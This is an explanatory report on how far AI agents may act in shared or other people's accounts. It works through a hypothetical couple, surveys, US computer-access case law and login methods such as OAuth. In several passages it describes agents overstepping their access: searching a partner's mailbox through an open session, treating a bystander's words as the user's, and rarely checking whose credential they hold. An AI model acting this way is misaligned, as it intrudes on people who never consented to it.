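# Consent and authority when AI agents act on shared or other people's accounts

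## What does an AI agent see when it enters a shared account?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for someone in accounts and on devices. It can read and send email, change a phone plan, pay a bill or book a table. To do this, it needs access to an account on a platform, meaning the company that runs the service. Many accounts involve more people than the one named on the contract. For example, a couple may share a bank account, one parent may hold the phone plan for the whole family, or a mailbox may stay open on a tablet that the whole household uses. The people who share these accounts mostly know who may do what, but they have rarely written it down, and an agent enters the account without that knowledge.

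Ana and Ben, an imaginary couple, have several of these arrangements. Ben has a phone plan in his name that includes a line for Ana. They share a bank account. Ana's email is still open on the family tablet, where she once looked something up. She also has an agent on her own phone that is logged in to her accounts.

### How common this is

Sharing passwords is common among couples, at least in the United States. *Dating and Relationships in the Digital Age* (Vogels and Anderson, 2020) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 4,860 US adults, conducted in October 2019. Among those who were married, living with a partner or in a committed relationship, 75% had at some point given their partner the password or passcode to their phone, 62% to their email and 42% to their social media. Sharing of email passwords varied most with the kind of relationship, from 70% of married people to 50% of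 unmarried people living with a partner and 22% of people in committed relationships living apart.

These figures are seven years old and leave out parents, grown children and flatmates. They include passwords shared only once, for any reason, but not access that needs no password, like Ana's mailbox on the tablet. The Advocate (2014) reported an older Pew study that did look at joint use and found that 27% of couples shared an email account.

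It is much less clear what a shared passcode permits. In the 2019 survey, seven in ten of all adults said it was rarely or never acceptable to look through a partner's phone without the partner's knowledge, but 34% of those with partners had done so. A partner who wants to monitor or control someone can use the same access. Considered alongside the 75% who had given out their passcode, the disapproval suggests that most people do not regard sharing a passcode as ongoing permission to look through their phone. However, neither question covered what people meant to allow when they shared it.

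Personal agents came into wide use in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its Muse agent in the United States on 8 September. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts by late October, according to Global News's *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). About a quarter of users used it daily. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reported that shopping was the most common use and that people also connected Muse to their email and calendars. Meta launched it in the UK in late November. Rivals were further behind. OpenAI limited its Dots agent to high-paying users, and Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini Spark lacked many of Muse's abilities, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*.

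International Business Times' *Meta's Muse AI Agent Tops 3.4 Million Downloads and Hits No. 1* reports that 58% of 1,500 US consumers surveyed by the investment bank Oppenheimer would not share passwords with any AI agent. But in a household, one willing person is enough to give an agent access to a shared account. If Ben connects the joint bank account to an agent, it can see Ana's spending even if she refuses to use one herself.

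### How an agent gets in

Every way into an account depends on a credential, which is anything that opens the account, such as a password, the passcode to Ana's phone, a one-time code or an access token. Authentication is the check that a credential is valid. If Ben types Ana's email password, the mail service lets him in because it checks only that the password is right. A session is the period in which a device stays logged in without asking for the credential again. Ana typed her password on the tablet once, and anyone who taps the mail app there can still open her mailbox.

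Authorization is permission to do a particular thing, from someone entitled to give it. Suppose Ana calls from work and asks Ben to find the plumber's number in her email. The scope of her permission, meaning the actions and purposes it covers, includes looking for the number but not reading messages from her sister, even though Ben can open those just as easily.

The simplest way for an agent to enter an account is with a password that somebody types or stores. Muse runs on its own cloud computer, and a user can type a password into the browser there. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the password goes into secure storage, and Muse can use it without seeing it. 1Password has a version for Anthropic's Claude in which the agent requests access, the user approves in a desktop app, and the password manager fills in the login, including the one-time code. Keeping the password away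 from the model guards against leaks, but it doesn't establish whose password it is. If Ben's password manager holds Ana's email login, Ben can let the agent into Ana's email by approving its request.

An access token works like a password that allows only certain actions. The user logs in to the service and approves a list of permissions, and the service then gives the agent's software a string of characters that lets it use the account within those permissions. For example, a Muse user can let the agent read email but not send it, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). But *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that OAuth, the usual standard for such tokens, assumes the software acts for one human with part of that human's permissions. OAuth also assumes that the person who approved the permissions had the right to grant them.

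Some agents use a virtual mouse and keyboard to work in a browser or desktop that is already logged in, a method that Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* describes. Such an agent inherits whatever sessions are open. Nobody has to hand over a credential or approve a list of permissions, so nobody has to stop and think about whose account it is. If Ben asks an agent on the tablet to find the receipt for the washing machine while Ana's mailbox is open, the agent searches her mail.

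An agent probably gets the most access when it controls an unlocked phone. If it can tap and type on Ana's phone, it can use every app she is logged in to. It can also read the one-time codes and password-reset links that platforms send by text and email, so it can get into accounts she isn't logged in to. Meta says Muse guards against part of this by ignoring one-time codes and reset links in email accounts that users connect.

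Possession of a device is also weak evidence of who is using it. *Unified Agent* (2026), a design for agents that follow a user across devices, treats activity on a device as a sign of relevance, "not identity or authorization", especially when people share the device. It recommends asking for confirmation when the evidence is uncertain or stale.

### The people in one account

An agent in a shared account may be dealing with the interests of several people. The roles below recur across phone plans, bank accounts, mailboxes and devices.

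| Role | Who that is | In Ana and Ben's household |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | The person in whose name the account stands with the provider | Ben for the phone plan, Ana for her email |
| Co-holder | One of two or more people in whose names an account stands | Ana and Ben at the bank |
| Administrator | The person whom the provider lets manage other people's lines, profiles or devices | Ben, for Ana's line |
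| Payer | The person whose money pays for the service | Both, if the phone bill comes out of the joint account |
| Everyday user | The person who uses a line, profile or device, in whoever's name it stands | Ana for her line, both for the tablet |
| People in the contents | Those whose messages or data the account contains | Ana's sister, who writes to her |
| Requester | The person giving the agent its instructions at the moment | Whoever is typing |
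| Affected person | Anyone other than the requester whose money, information, movement or access the action changes | Ana, if Ben has an agent suspend her line |

One person can fill several of these roles, and the combination varies by account. Ben is both holder and administrator of the phone plan, but the call and location data from Ana's line are about Ana. Who is the requester and who is the affected person depends on the action, so two people can swap these roles within minutes. If Ana tells her agent to move the savings out of the joint account, Ben is the affected person.

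People who only appear in an account are the least likely to know that an agent is working in it. Meta acknowledges that Muse may receive information about people who don't use it through emails or calendar invitations, and says it does not link this information to any Meta account. For example, *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (The Paypers, 2026) repeats a Reuters report that a Meta employee received a reminder to answer a relative's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The relative presumably meant only the employee to read the message.

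### One "user" for all of them

Very little of that table reaches the agent. A language model processes a single sequence of text containing the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever the websites and accounts return. Human input normally appears under one label, "user". In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the term "single-user assumption" for organizing information and authority around one primary user. They say the assumption also appears in training, where developers tune a model to answer that one user and commonly reduce people's preferences to a single score.

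So when Ben picks up Ana's phone and types to her agent, his words go in under the same label as hers. This is easy to do, since people talk to Muse in an ordinary chat, in its own app or in WhatsApp. The notes the agent keeps about Ana can also shape what it does for Ben, and it can save a remark of Ben's as a fact about Ana. Chen and colleagues found both problems in the 58 studies they reviewed. Assistants exposed stored data to other users and treated a third party's speech as the primary user's own. The review included only studies that traced a risk, observed or anticipated, so it documents how the assumption fails but can't be used to estimate how often.

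The account itself could often supply part of the missing information. A mailbox displays an address, and a phone plan's page usually lists its lines. But the agent has to look. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on two models that had logged in to simulated apps with another person's credential. One checked the profile in only 12 of 98 runs, and the other in 5 of 116. Even an agent that looks will learn only who holds the account, because the page doesn't show who is asking the agent to act.

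Approval prompts do not close this gap. Before Muse sends an email or buys something, it shows the user the planned action and waits for approval, while a separate security agent checks its actions against the permissions the user has granted. These are sensible protections against a mistaken or hijacked agent, but if Ben is holding Ana's phone, Ben sees the prompt. Meta also says that on Facebook, Instagram and Threads the agent "can only see what you can see". In a household where accounts are left logged in, Ben can see much more than anyone has agreed to let him look at.

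Zhang and Xu argue in *Delegation Rights* (2026) that for much of the internet's history the account holder was also the person operating the account, and that agents make this assumption less reliable. Pew's figures suggest it was never very reliable among couples. But a person who borrows a login generally knows whose it is. When Ben scrolls through the mailbox on the tablet, he knows he is reading Ana's mail. An agent is new in that it can finish the errand from the same screen without ever considering whose mail it is.

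A working login therefore doesn't settle who owns an account in this household, who agreed to its settings, or whether access amounts to permission. The phone company lists Ana's line as Ben's, although only she uses it, and the bank account belongs to both of them. If location sharing is on for Ana's line, the setting looks the same whether Ana chose it, Ben chose it and told her, or Ben chose it without telling her. Ana's mailbox opens for anyone who taps the tablet, so an agent that Ben has sent to find a receipt could just as easily forward or delete her messages.

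## Does having the password mean having permission?

US courts and legal scholars considered this question long before agents existed, in disputes over one person using another's login. Many of these disputes fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1984 federal law against computer break-ins. The law makes accessing a computer "without authorization" a crime but does not define the phrase. A judge in such a case decides whether someone broke the law. Ana would probably care more about whether Ben did something she hadn't agreed to, and the two questions can have different answers.

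### The case for presuming permission

A mail service accepts a working login because it has no practical way to check what two people have agreed privately. This usually does little harm, because couples often share passwords willingly, as Pew's figures suggest. If Ben knows Ana's email password, she probably told him.

In a 2016 dissent in *United States v. Nosal*, federal appeals judge Reinhardt defended ordinary password sharing as "ubiquitous, useful, and generally harmless". An office worker might ask a friend to log in to his email and print a boarding pass, one spouse might ask the other to pay a bill on the bank's website, or someone might log on as a colleague who is out of the office to send him a document he needs urgently. All of this may break a company's rules, but Reinhardt thought most people would call it authorized. The people who receive these passwords have good reason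 to believe they may use them, and they may never have seen the policies that forbid it.

Asking for permission at every step would also defeat the purpose of sharing the password. If Ben had to call Ana back before opening each message, she might as well look up the plumber's number herself.

This is a good argument against treating every borrowed login as suspicious. But in each of Reinhardt's examples, the account holder would want the errand done, and in most they asked for it. Reinhardt would accept permission from either the account holder or the owner of the computer system, and would still count anyone who steals or guesses a password as a hacker. So even this generous view depends on Ana's permission. Ben's knowing the password is evidence that she gave him permission, but the strength of that evidence depends on how he got access and what he does with it.

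### A session left open

Judge James Carr's ruling in *Lazette v. Kulmatycki* (2013) concerns a Gmail account left accessible by mistake. Sandi Lazette worked for Verizon, which gave her a BlackBerry and told her she could use it for personal email. In September 2010 she returned the phone to her supervisor, Chris Kulmatycki, mistakenly believing she had deleted her Gmail account from it. According to her complaint, Kulmatycki accessed 48,000 of her emails over the next eighteen months, including messages about her family, health and finances. She found out in May 2012 and changed her password.

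Lazette sued under several laws, including the Stored Communications Act. This federal law prohibits intentionally accessing an email service without authorization and thereby obtaining messages in "electronic storage". Verizon and Kulmatycki asked Carr to dismiss the case. They pointed out that the company owned the phone and Kulmatycki was allowed to use it. They also argued that Lazette had never told him not to read her email and had in effect consented by leaving the account on the phone.

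Carr rejected all of this. The law protects the email service, which ran on Gmail's server, so permission to use the phone did not give Kulmatycki permission to read what was on the server. Lazette's carelessness did not amount to consent either. Carr compared her to someone who forgets to lock the door when going out, not someone who leaves it open for a visitor. People can consent without saying so, but only if the circumstances show that they knowingly agreed. Even then, agreeing to random monitoring does not mean agreeing to have everything read.

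He added in a footnote that if Kulmatycki had been authorized to enter the account, he would also have been entitled to use her password. The argument from possession reverses this by inferring permission to enter from having the password. Permission to enter a house normally includes permission to use the key, but having a key doesn't show that someone has permission to enter, since they may have found it on the pavement.

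Carr was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so he took Lazette's allegations as true. He also read "electronic storage" narrowly, to cover emails that Lazette had not yet opened but not those she had opened and left in her mailbox. Some courts disagree about opened emails. Mintz's *Employers Accessing Employees Personal Email Account* (2017) describes a similar suit by an employee named Edwards. The court let her claim proceed, but said that to win she would have to prove that the emails were either unopened or stored as backups.

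Carr's discussion of family computers matters more for Ana. The defendants cited two state rulings, *White v. White* (New Jersey, 2001) and *State v. Poling* (Ohio, 2010), in which one family member had read another's email on a family computer. Carr distinguished these cases because they involved joint users of a shared computer, whereas Lazette could no longer use the phone once she had returned it. He did not say that sharing a computer gives people permission to read each other's email, but a court could use his distinction to treat a household tablet differently from a returned work phone.

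### A permission since withdrawn

Suppose Ana gives Ben her email password while they are together, and they later separate. She tells him to stay out of her email but forgets to change the password. The mail service will still let him in, because nothing it checks has changed.

Courts have dealt with this question mostly in workplace cases. *Norms of Computer Trespass* (Kerr, 2016) discusses the case of Robert Steele, who resigned as a backup system administrator but kept using a hidden account he had set up on his employer's network. The company had neglected to change the password, but a federal appeals court held that this oversight did not mean the company wanted him to keep his access.

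The best-known case is that of David Nosal, who left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry to set up a competitor. Two colleagues joined him, and the firm cancelled all three logins. Three times in 2005, the colleagues borrowed the login of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked at Korn/Ferry and lent it willingly. They used it to search the firm's confidential database of more than a million executives. A jury convicted Nosal as an accomplice, and the trial judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

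In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld the conviction by two votes to one. The *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Schmidt, Riordan and colleagues, 2017), which asked the Supreme Court to take up the case, reprints the majority's opinion. The majority held that Korn/Ferry controlled permission to use the database, so once the firm had revoked that permission, the assistant could not restore it by lending her password. The majority also noted that a password can expire while its owner remains authorized. Whether a password works therefore doesn't prove whether the person using it has permission.

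The ruling's effect on families is less clear. The majority wrote that the ruling would not cover "innocent conduct, such as family password sharing", partly because Nosal's offence required an intent to defraud. Reinhardt replied that "without authorization" must have the same meaning in a broader part of the same law, which requires no such intent. Suppose a bank tells its customers that nobody else may use their accounts, and a husband gives his wife his password so she can pay a bill. If only the bank can give permission, and the wife knows it has refused, she is in the same position as Nosal's colleagues.

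Reinhardt seems right that the majority offered families a reassurance without a rule to support it. But his solution would let anyone with a willing insider get around a ban. An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *United States v. Nosal (Nosal II)* (2017), proposes a compromise in which people could rely on an account holder's permission unless the system's owner had expressly banned them. This would protect most household sharing and still allow Nosal's conviction. The comment adds that courts should check whether the account holder gave permission because of deception or coercion. That matters if one partner has pressured the other into handing over a password.

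After the separation, Ben lacks permission under either view. The majority required the system owner's permission, while Reinhardt would have accepted the account holder's instead. The mail company never agreed to let Ben into Ana's account, and Ana has told him to stay out.

### A password used for another purpose

When Ana asks Ben to find the plumber's number, she lets him into her email for that one errand. Kerr proposed a test that fits this case well. He argues that when a company gives someone a password-protected account, it authorizes that person and anyone acting on their behalf, so someone who borrows the login is authorized only while acting for the account holder. Kerr calls such a person an "agent", in the older legal sense of a human who acts for another.

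Kerr gave his assistant the password to a Gmail account so she could collect his students' assignments. While she did so, she was legally standing in for him. He contrasts her with Brian Rich, who secretly paid an employee of another company for its login to a financial website and then used the site for his own profit. In Kerr's view, Rich was in the same position as someone who had stolen or guessed the password. If account holders could pass on unlimited access to anyone they liked, the website's decision about whom to admit would have no effect.

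In June 2026, Kerr restated the test in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, writing that a borrower is authorized "when—and only when" acting for the account holder. Both times, he drew on an Oregon case about a house key.

*Douglas v. Humble Oil & Refining Company* (1968) involved a man who ran a service station for Humble Oil and had fallen behind on his payments. While Douglas was away, one of his employees had a key to his house so that he could feed the family's pets. Preston, who supervised Humble's outlets in the region, asked the employee to let him in, went through the house, and took an adding machine, business records and some of Douglas's personal records. When Douglas and his wife sued, the defendants argued that Preston hadn't trespassed, because the employee had consented to his entry. The Oregon Supreme Court disagreed, in an opinion by Justice Goodwin. Douglas had given the employee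 the key only for feeding the pets, so a jury could find that Preston had entered without authorization.

The court was deciding about Preston, although Kerr summarizes the case as one about an employee who used the key for the wrong reason. The court said only that the employee "may also have been a trespasser". The focus on Preston makes the case more useful here, because it shows that someone given a key for one purpose can't necessarily let anyone else in. But it was a civil suit over a house, so it supports Kerr's view of computer crime only by analogy.

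Kerr's test fits less well when people share an account as a favour. In his example, Ann gives Bob her Netflix password and tells him to feel free to use it. Bob is hardly acting as Ann's representative when he watches a film for his own enjoyment. Kerr admits that this case is murky, but suggests that such a general invitation may create a very broad authorization, and says Bob would rarely be guilty of a crime anyway. To convict him, a prosecutor would probably have to show that Bob knew, or hoped, that he was going beyond what Ann allowed. The *Harvard Law Review* comment adds that, under the ordinary law on representatives, people who act for their own gain can lose their authority. Kerr's test could therefore make companies criminally liable if their tools connect to a user's accounts and they profit from the data.

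For Ana and Ben, it seems better to ask what she let him do than whether he was acting for her. Ana can let Ben use her account for his own benefit, but the scope of her permission limits him either way.

The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* might seem to contradict this. According to Dorsey & Whitney's *The Supreme Court Update* (2021), Nathan Van Buren was a police sergeant who was allowed to search a state database only for law enforcement purposes. An acquaintance paid him to look up a license plate, and he did. A lower court convicted him of exceeding his authorized access under the CFAA.

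The Supreme Court sided with Van Buren by six votes to three. The syllabus, or official summary, of *Van Buren v. United States* describes the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that people either can or cannot access a computer system, and either can or cannot access particular areas within it. Van Buren could access the database, so using it for an improper reason was not a crime under the CFAA. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* notes that an employer who wants to rely on this law now has to block access, since a policy restricting the purposes of access isn't enough.

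Jackson & Campbell's *SCOTUS Opinion* reports that the majority worried the government's reading would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". The dissenting justices thought Van Buren had exceeded his access by using it in circumstances his department had expressly forbidden. According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, the Court did not settle whether a barrier to access has to be technical.

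If the password is the only gate, Ben can go anywhere in Ana's mailbox once she has given it to him. But Van Buren used access that his own department had given him, and Kerr had already distinguished this from a borrowed login in his 2016 article. Kerr argues that a system owner who gives someone an account lets them in for any purpose, but the account holder can pass on only a narrower permission to act for them. This view, which Kerr still held in 2026, is compatible with *Van Buren*. But the case doesn't show that Kerr is right about Ben, because it didn't involve a borrowed password.

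The decision also did not make the sergeant's search permissible, because his department's rule against such searches applied whether or not breaking it was a federal crime.

### Ana's email on the family tablet

Now suppose that Ben picks up the tablet, finds Ana's mailbox open and reads a message from her sister. Ana logged in to look something up for herself, which doesn't show that she agreed to let anyone else read her email. If she knew the mailbox was still open and had often watched Ben check it for delivery times without objecting, he could reasonably assume that she didn't mind him doing that, but her sister's messages would still be private.

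It is harder to say whether Ben has broken the law. On Carr's reasoning, his right to use the tablet doesn't extend to the email on the server, and Ana didn't consent by forgetting to log out. But they both use the tablet, so a court might follow the family-computer cases that Carr set aside. If the court shared Carr's reading of "electronic storage", the Stored Communications Act would protect the message only if Ana had not opened it, even though opening it has no bearing on whether she wanted Ben to read it.

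The CFAA is no clearer. Under Kerr's test, Ben is unauthorized if he knows he isn't acting for Ana. Under *Van Buren*, he could argue the gate was up, since the mailbox was already open. Every US state also has its own law against unauthorized computer access, and these laws differ, as do those of other countries.

So Ben might break neither federal law by reading a message that Ana never meant him to see. But if Ana asks him to log in to her bank account and pay a bill, he has her permission and, on Reinhardt's reading of the *Nosal* majority, could still be committing a crime if he knows the bank forbids it.

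If Ben knows the mailbox is Ana's and asks an agent to search it, he is in no better position than if he had read it himself. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that the user, not the AI tool, was accessing a website, although the ruling depended on how that tool worked. *Douglas* also counts against Ben, because Preston could not rely on the consent of an employee who had no authority to let him into the house, and Ben has no authority to let anyone into Ana's mailbox.

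Suppose instead that Ana has asked Ben to find the plumber's number, and he gives the job to an agent. The errand is still hers, but the agent may open other messages while it looks, and copies may leave the tablet. The shopping assistant in the August ruling took screenshots of the user's browser and sent them to the servers of its maker, Perplexity, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Ana agreed to let Ben look in her email, but she didn't necessarily agree to send parts of it to a company she may never have heard of.

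An agent also makes it much easier to do what Carr called "reading everything". Kulmatycki took eighteen months to get through 48,000 emails. Somebody who would never spend that long on a partner's mailbox might still ask an agent to summarize it.

The law may protect Ana least when Ben has done nothing wrong. For example, he might ask the agent to find the washing machine receipt, assuming it will search his email, but it searches Ana's. Both the Stored Communications Act and the broad part of the CFAA apply only to people who intentionally gain access without authorization. Ben didn't know the agent was in Ana's mailbox, so he probably hasn't broken either law. Ana still hasn't permitted the search, and Ben may not find out about it unless the agent checks the name on the account and tells him.

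## What authority does an agent receive when a user lets it log in?

Suppose Ana asks her agent to reorder coffee and lets it use her Amazon account. Because both the account and the errand are hers, nobody in the household has a reason to object, but Amazon might. US courts have mostly dealt with agents and similar tools in disputes like this one, where a platform wants to keep out a tool its customers have chosen to use and judges had to decide whose permission counts.

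### Permission from the customer and from the platform

In 2006, Power Ventures started a website where people could manage their accounts on several social networks in one place. Customers let Power into their Facebook accounts to act for them. Facebook sent a letter telling Power to stop and tried to block its internet addresses, and Power took steps to get around the block. In 2008, Facebook sued under the CFAA, the anti-hacking law at issue in *Nosal*.

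The Ninth Circuit ruled on the case in July 2016, a week after its *Nosal* decision. According to Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Vachani* (2016), the court held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA, but that Power was liable because it continued after Facebook explicitly withdrew permission. Its customers' consent was not enough. Power "needed authorization both from individual Facebook users", who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored it, the court wrote in a passage quoted in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026).

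The judges compared Power to someone who is lent the key to a friend's safe deposit box to borrow some jewellery, but arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can throw that person out, whatever the friend has agreed to.

Power asked the court to reconsider. One of its lawyers, Orin Kerr, argues that people acting for an account holder share the holder's right to log in. Power Ventures' *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2016) objected that the court cited no legal authority for its bank comparison. It also argued that people delegate access all the time, for example when they use a program to move their email between services. If a platform could make such help a crime by objecting to it, the customer who asked for the help would presumably be guilty of aiding the crime. The court later amended its opinion but kept the rule that Power needed both permissions.

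Power had also used its access to send messages promoting its own website, so it was an imperfect example of a tool that acts only for its customers.

### Who is logging in when an agent shops?

Ten years later, Amazon had a similar dispute with Perplexity over an AI agent. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon had warned Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity went ahead anyway and chose not to send a user-agent string, a short piece of text that would have let Amazon detect when the Assistant was active. Amazon tried to block the Assistant, demanded that Perplexity stop, and sued in November 2025.

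On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She followed *Power Ventures*, finding that the Assistant entered these accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She considered the question close, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit paused her order before it took effect.

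On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges lifted the order altogether. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, so the judges first asked who was accessing Amazon's computers. The judges in *Power Ventures* had assumed that Power was accessing Facebook's.

With Comet, only the browser on the customer's own computer communicates with Amazon. When a customer asks for a product, the Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. The judges therefore concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon and Perplexity was not. They also ruled out the Assistant, because "whoever" means a person and the Assistant is a tool, however advanced.

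The judges also relied on the principle that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. If Perplexity were guilty of unauthorized access, its customers might be guilty of helping. The judges doubted that Congress meant to make criminals of people who use a browser to shop.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout, and Amazon replied that an agent does far more than a browser. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges did not choose between these positions.

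Amazon then asked for a new hearing before eleven judges. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's example of a customer who tells the Assistant to "order paper towels" without naming a shop. In that example, Perplexity's system picks Amazon, logs in with the customer's stored credentials and clicks through to the checkout. Amazon argued that the customer never chose to visit Amazon, so Perplexity must be the one accessing it. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

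Amazon's example shows a weakness in treating the agent purely as a tool. The same problem arises in a household when Ben asks for the washing machine receipt and the agent chooses which mailbox to open. If it opens Ana's, it is odd to say that Ben accessed her email, since he never chose to open it. But under the August ruling, the agent can't have accessed it either. Perplexity's customers, by contrast, let the Assistant into their own accounts.

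### What the ruling left open

The judges ruled at an early stage on whether Amazon was likely to win, so their conclusion is not a final verdict. The ruling also binds only federal courts in the western states.

Because the judges found that Perplexity wasn't accessing Amazon's computers, they did not decide whether it would have needed Amazon's permission to do so. *Power Ventures* therefore still applies to any company that does access a platform's computers.

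Platforms can also still use contracts. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service, and they left open other claims, such as trespass. Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of customers who break its rules on agents, though Wu found nothing in the record suggesting it had done so. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks whether a ruling that clears Perplexity leaves its customers more exposed to lawsuits. If the customer is the one accessing Amazon, Amazon could sue the customer.

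The most important question the ruling leaves open may be how to treat agents that run on their maker's servers. The judges declined to say what would happen if Perplexity controlled the Assistant in a way that let it enter Amazon's servers. Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and other companies' websites, but many agents now rely on such connections. Muse, for example, has its own cloud computer, so when it opens a shop's website, the request comes from the cloud and not from Ana's phone. A court could reasonably treat Meta more like Power Ventures than like Perplexity.

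### May a platform refuse an agent?

Platforms have some good reasons to refuse agents. They have to be able to shut out hostile software, and they may have trouble telling helpful agents from harmful ones. Amazon said it had to build new systems to detect Comet's traffic. In its request for a new hearing, it described agents as "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive" and argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to decide how such agents enter their systems. Goldman asks why the law shouldn't support a refusal as clear as Amazon's, but warns that companies tend to claim more control than they need.

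For people who share accounts, the best reason to make agents identify themselves is probably that a platform can take extra care with an agent only if it can tell that one is at work. For example, it could ask the account holder before the agent forwards a year of email. This reason doesn't justify banning agents.

Platforms also have commercial reasons to object to agents. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* puts Amazon's advertising revenue at roughly $68.6 billion in 2025, and an agent doesn't look at advertisements. Amazon has blocked dozens of outside agents, but it runs its own agent, Buy for Me, which shops on other retailers' websites. If every platform could make an agent illegal by objecting to it, customers could use only the agents that each platform allowed.

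The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups supported Perplexity in court. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) emphasizes that the Assistant looks only at information its users are allowed to see, and does so at their request and with their consent. The ACLU was mainly concerned about journalists and researchers, who use similar automated tools to study platforms.

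Wu proposes that courts presume an agent following its user's directions inherits the user's authorization, regardless of whose computer the agent runs on. A platform could overcome the presumption by showing that the agent's maker had used the login for its own purposes. Wu bases this rule on the long-standing law on people who act for others. In 1834, for example, an English court held that an employer is responsible for what a servant does on the employer's errand but not for what the servant does on a detour of his own.

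Under this rule, a customer who asks an agent to buy something accepts that the agent's maker will process the request, but not that the maker may use the login for its own business. Wu would clear Perplexity because nothing in the record suggested that the company used the Assistant's access for anything except its customers' requests. Power Ventures would presumably have a weaker case because of its promotional messages.

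Wu also argues that customers don't lose their right of access by using a prohibited tool. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a support company used automated tools to download Oracle's files for Oracle's customers, which Oracle's terms banned. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate California's computer crime law, because the customers were entitled to the files.

Wu's rule seems better than one that depends on where the software runs. Ana gives the same permission whether her agent runs on her phone or in a data centre, and she may not know which. But the rule gives platforms little protection against agents that hide what they are. Wu would excuse Perplexity even if it disguised the Assistant to get past Amazon's blocks, since Amazon was objecting to the customers' software and not to the customers.

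### An agent can't inherit more than the requester has

In all of these cases, the person instructing the tool was using their own account. No court has yet applied the rulings to someone who sends an agent into a partner's account, but the August ruling and Wu's presumption both clearly imply that using an agent gives Ben no additional right to enter Ana's mailbox. If the agent is only Ben's tool, Ben is the one entering the mailbox, and he needs Ana's permission. If the agent inherits its user's authorization, it can inherit only the authorization Ben has.

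Any limit Ana has set for Ben therefore applies to his agent too. Otherwise he could get around the limit by having the agent act for him.

The agent may also have less permission than Ana gave Ben. As with the key in *Douglas*, Ana let Ben in, but that doesn't mean he may let others in. Whether an agent counts as Ben's way of doing the errand or as another party in her mailbox probably depends on what it does with her messages. An agent that finds the number and keeps nothing is like a search box, but one that stores her messages in its notes about Ben has gone beyond the errand.

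Wu's test is based on whose task the agent is carrying out. It works well in a dispute between an AI company and a shop over a customer's own account. But in a household, Ben's agent can faithfully carry out Ben's task and still have no right to use the account. Treating the agent as a tool therefore makes its authority depend on the requester's, which nobody can determine without knowing who the requester is.

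### What each kind of login proves

A platform's only information about the requester usually comes from the login. The common login methods reveal different amounts about the account, the agent and the person directing it.

An agent logged in with a typed password can do nearly everything the account holder can, and it may look to the platform like the account holder using a browser. A user-agent string can help the platform recognize an agent if its maker labels it honestly, but the maker can have the software send any string.

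1Password's tool for agents also has the user approve the login, but the user gives that approval to 1Password, and the mail service still receives an ordinary login. If the password manager also fills in the one-time code, the code no longer shows that a second device was involved.

With OAuth, the agent's software sends the user to the platform's own website to log in and approve a list of permissions, called scopes. The platform then gives the software a temporary code, which the software exchanges for an access token. The software includes the token with each later request, and the platform checks that the request falls within the approved scopes.

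This identifies the software to the platform and limits what the software can do. It is little evidence of who is giving instructions today, because the approval may have happened months ago. Someone other than the account holder may also have given the approval. If Ana is already logged in on the family tablet, her mail service may skip the password and go straight to the list of permissions, where Ben can tap "Allow". The resulting token may keep working after Ana logs out of the tablet, which would give Ben's agent lasting access to her mailbox.

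OAuth scopes also describe kinds of action, not purposes. A typical scope lets software read a mailbox. Ana gave Ben permission to read it to find the plumber's number, and no standard scope expresses that purpose.

With an ordinary token, a platform's records may show an agent's actions as if the account holder had taken them. An "on behalf of" token identifies both the account holder and the agent. Token Exchange, a 2020 extension to OAuth, provides a separate field for each. Ana's bank could then see that her agent made a payment, and could set a lower payment limit for the agent than for Ana. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper from the OpenID Foundation, favours this kind of delegation over letting agents impersonate their users.

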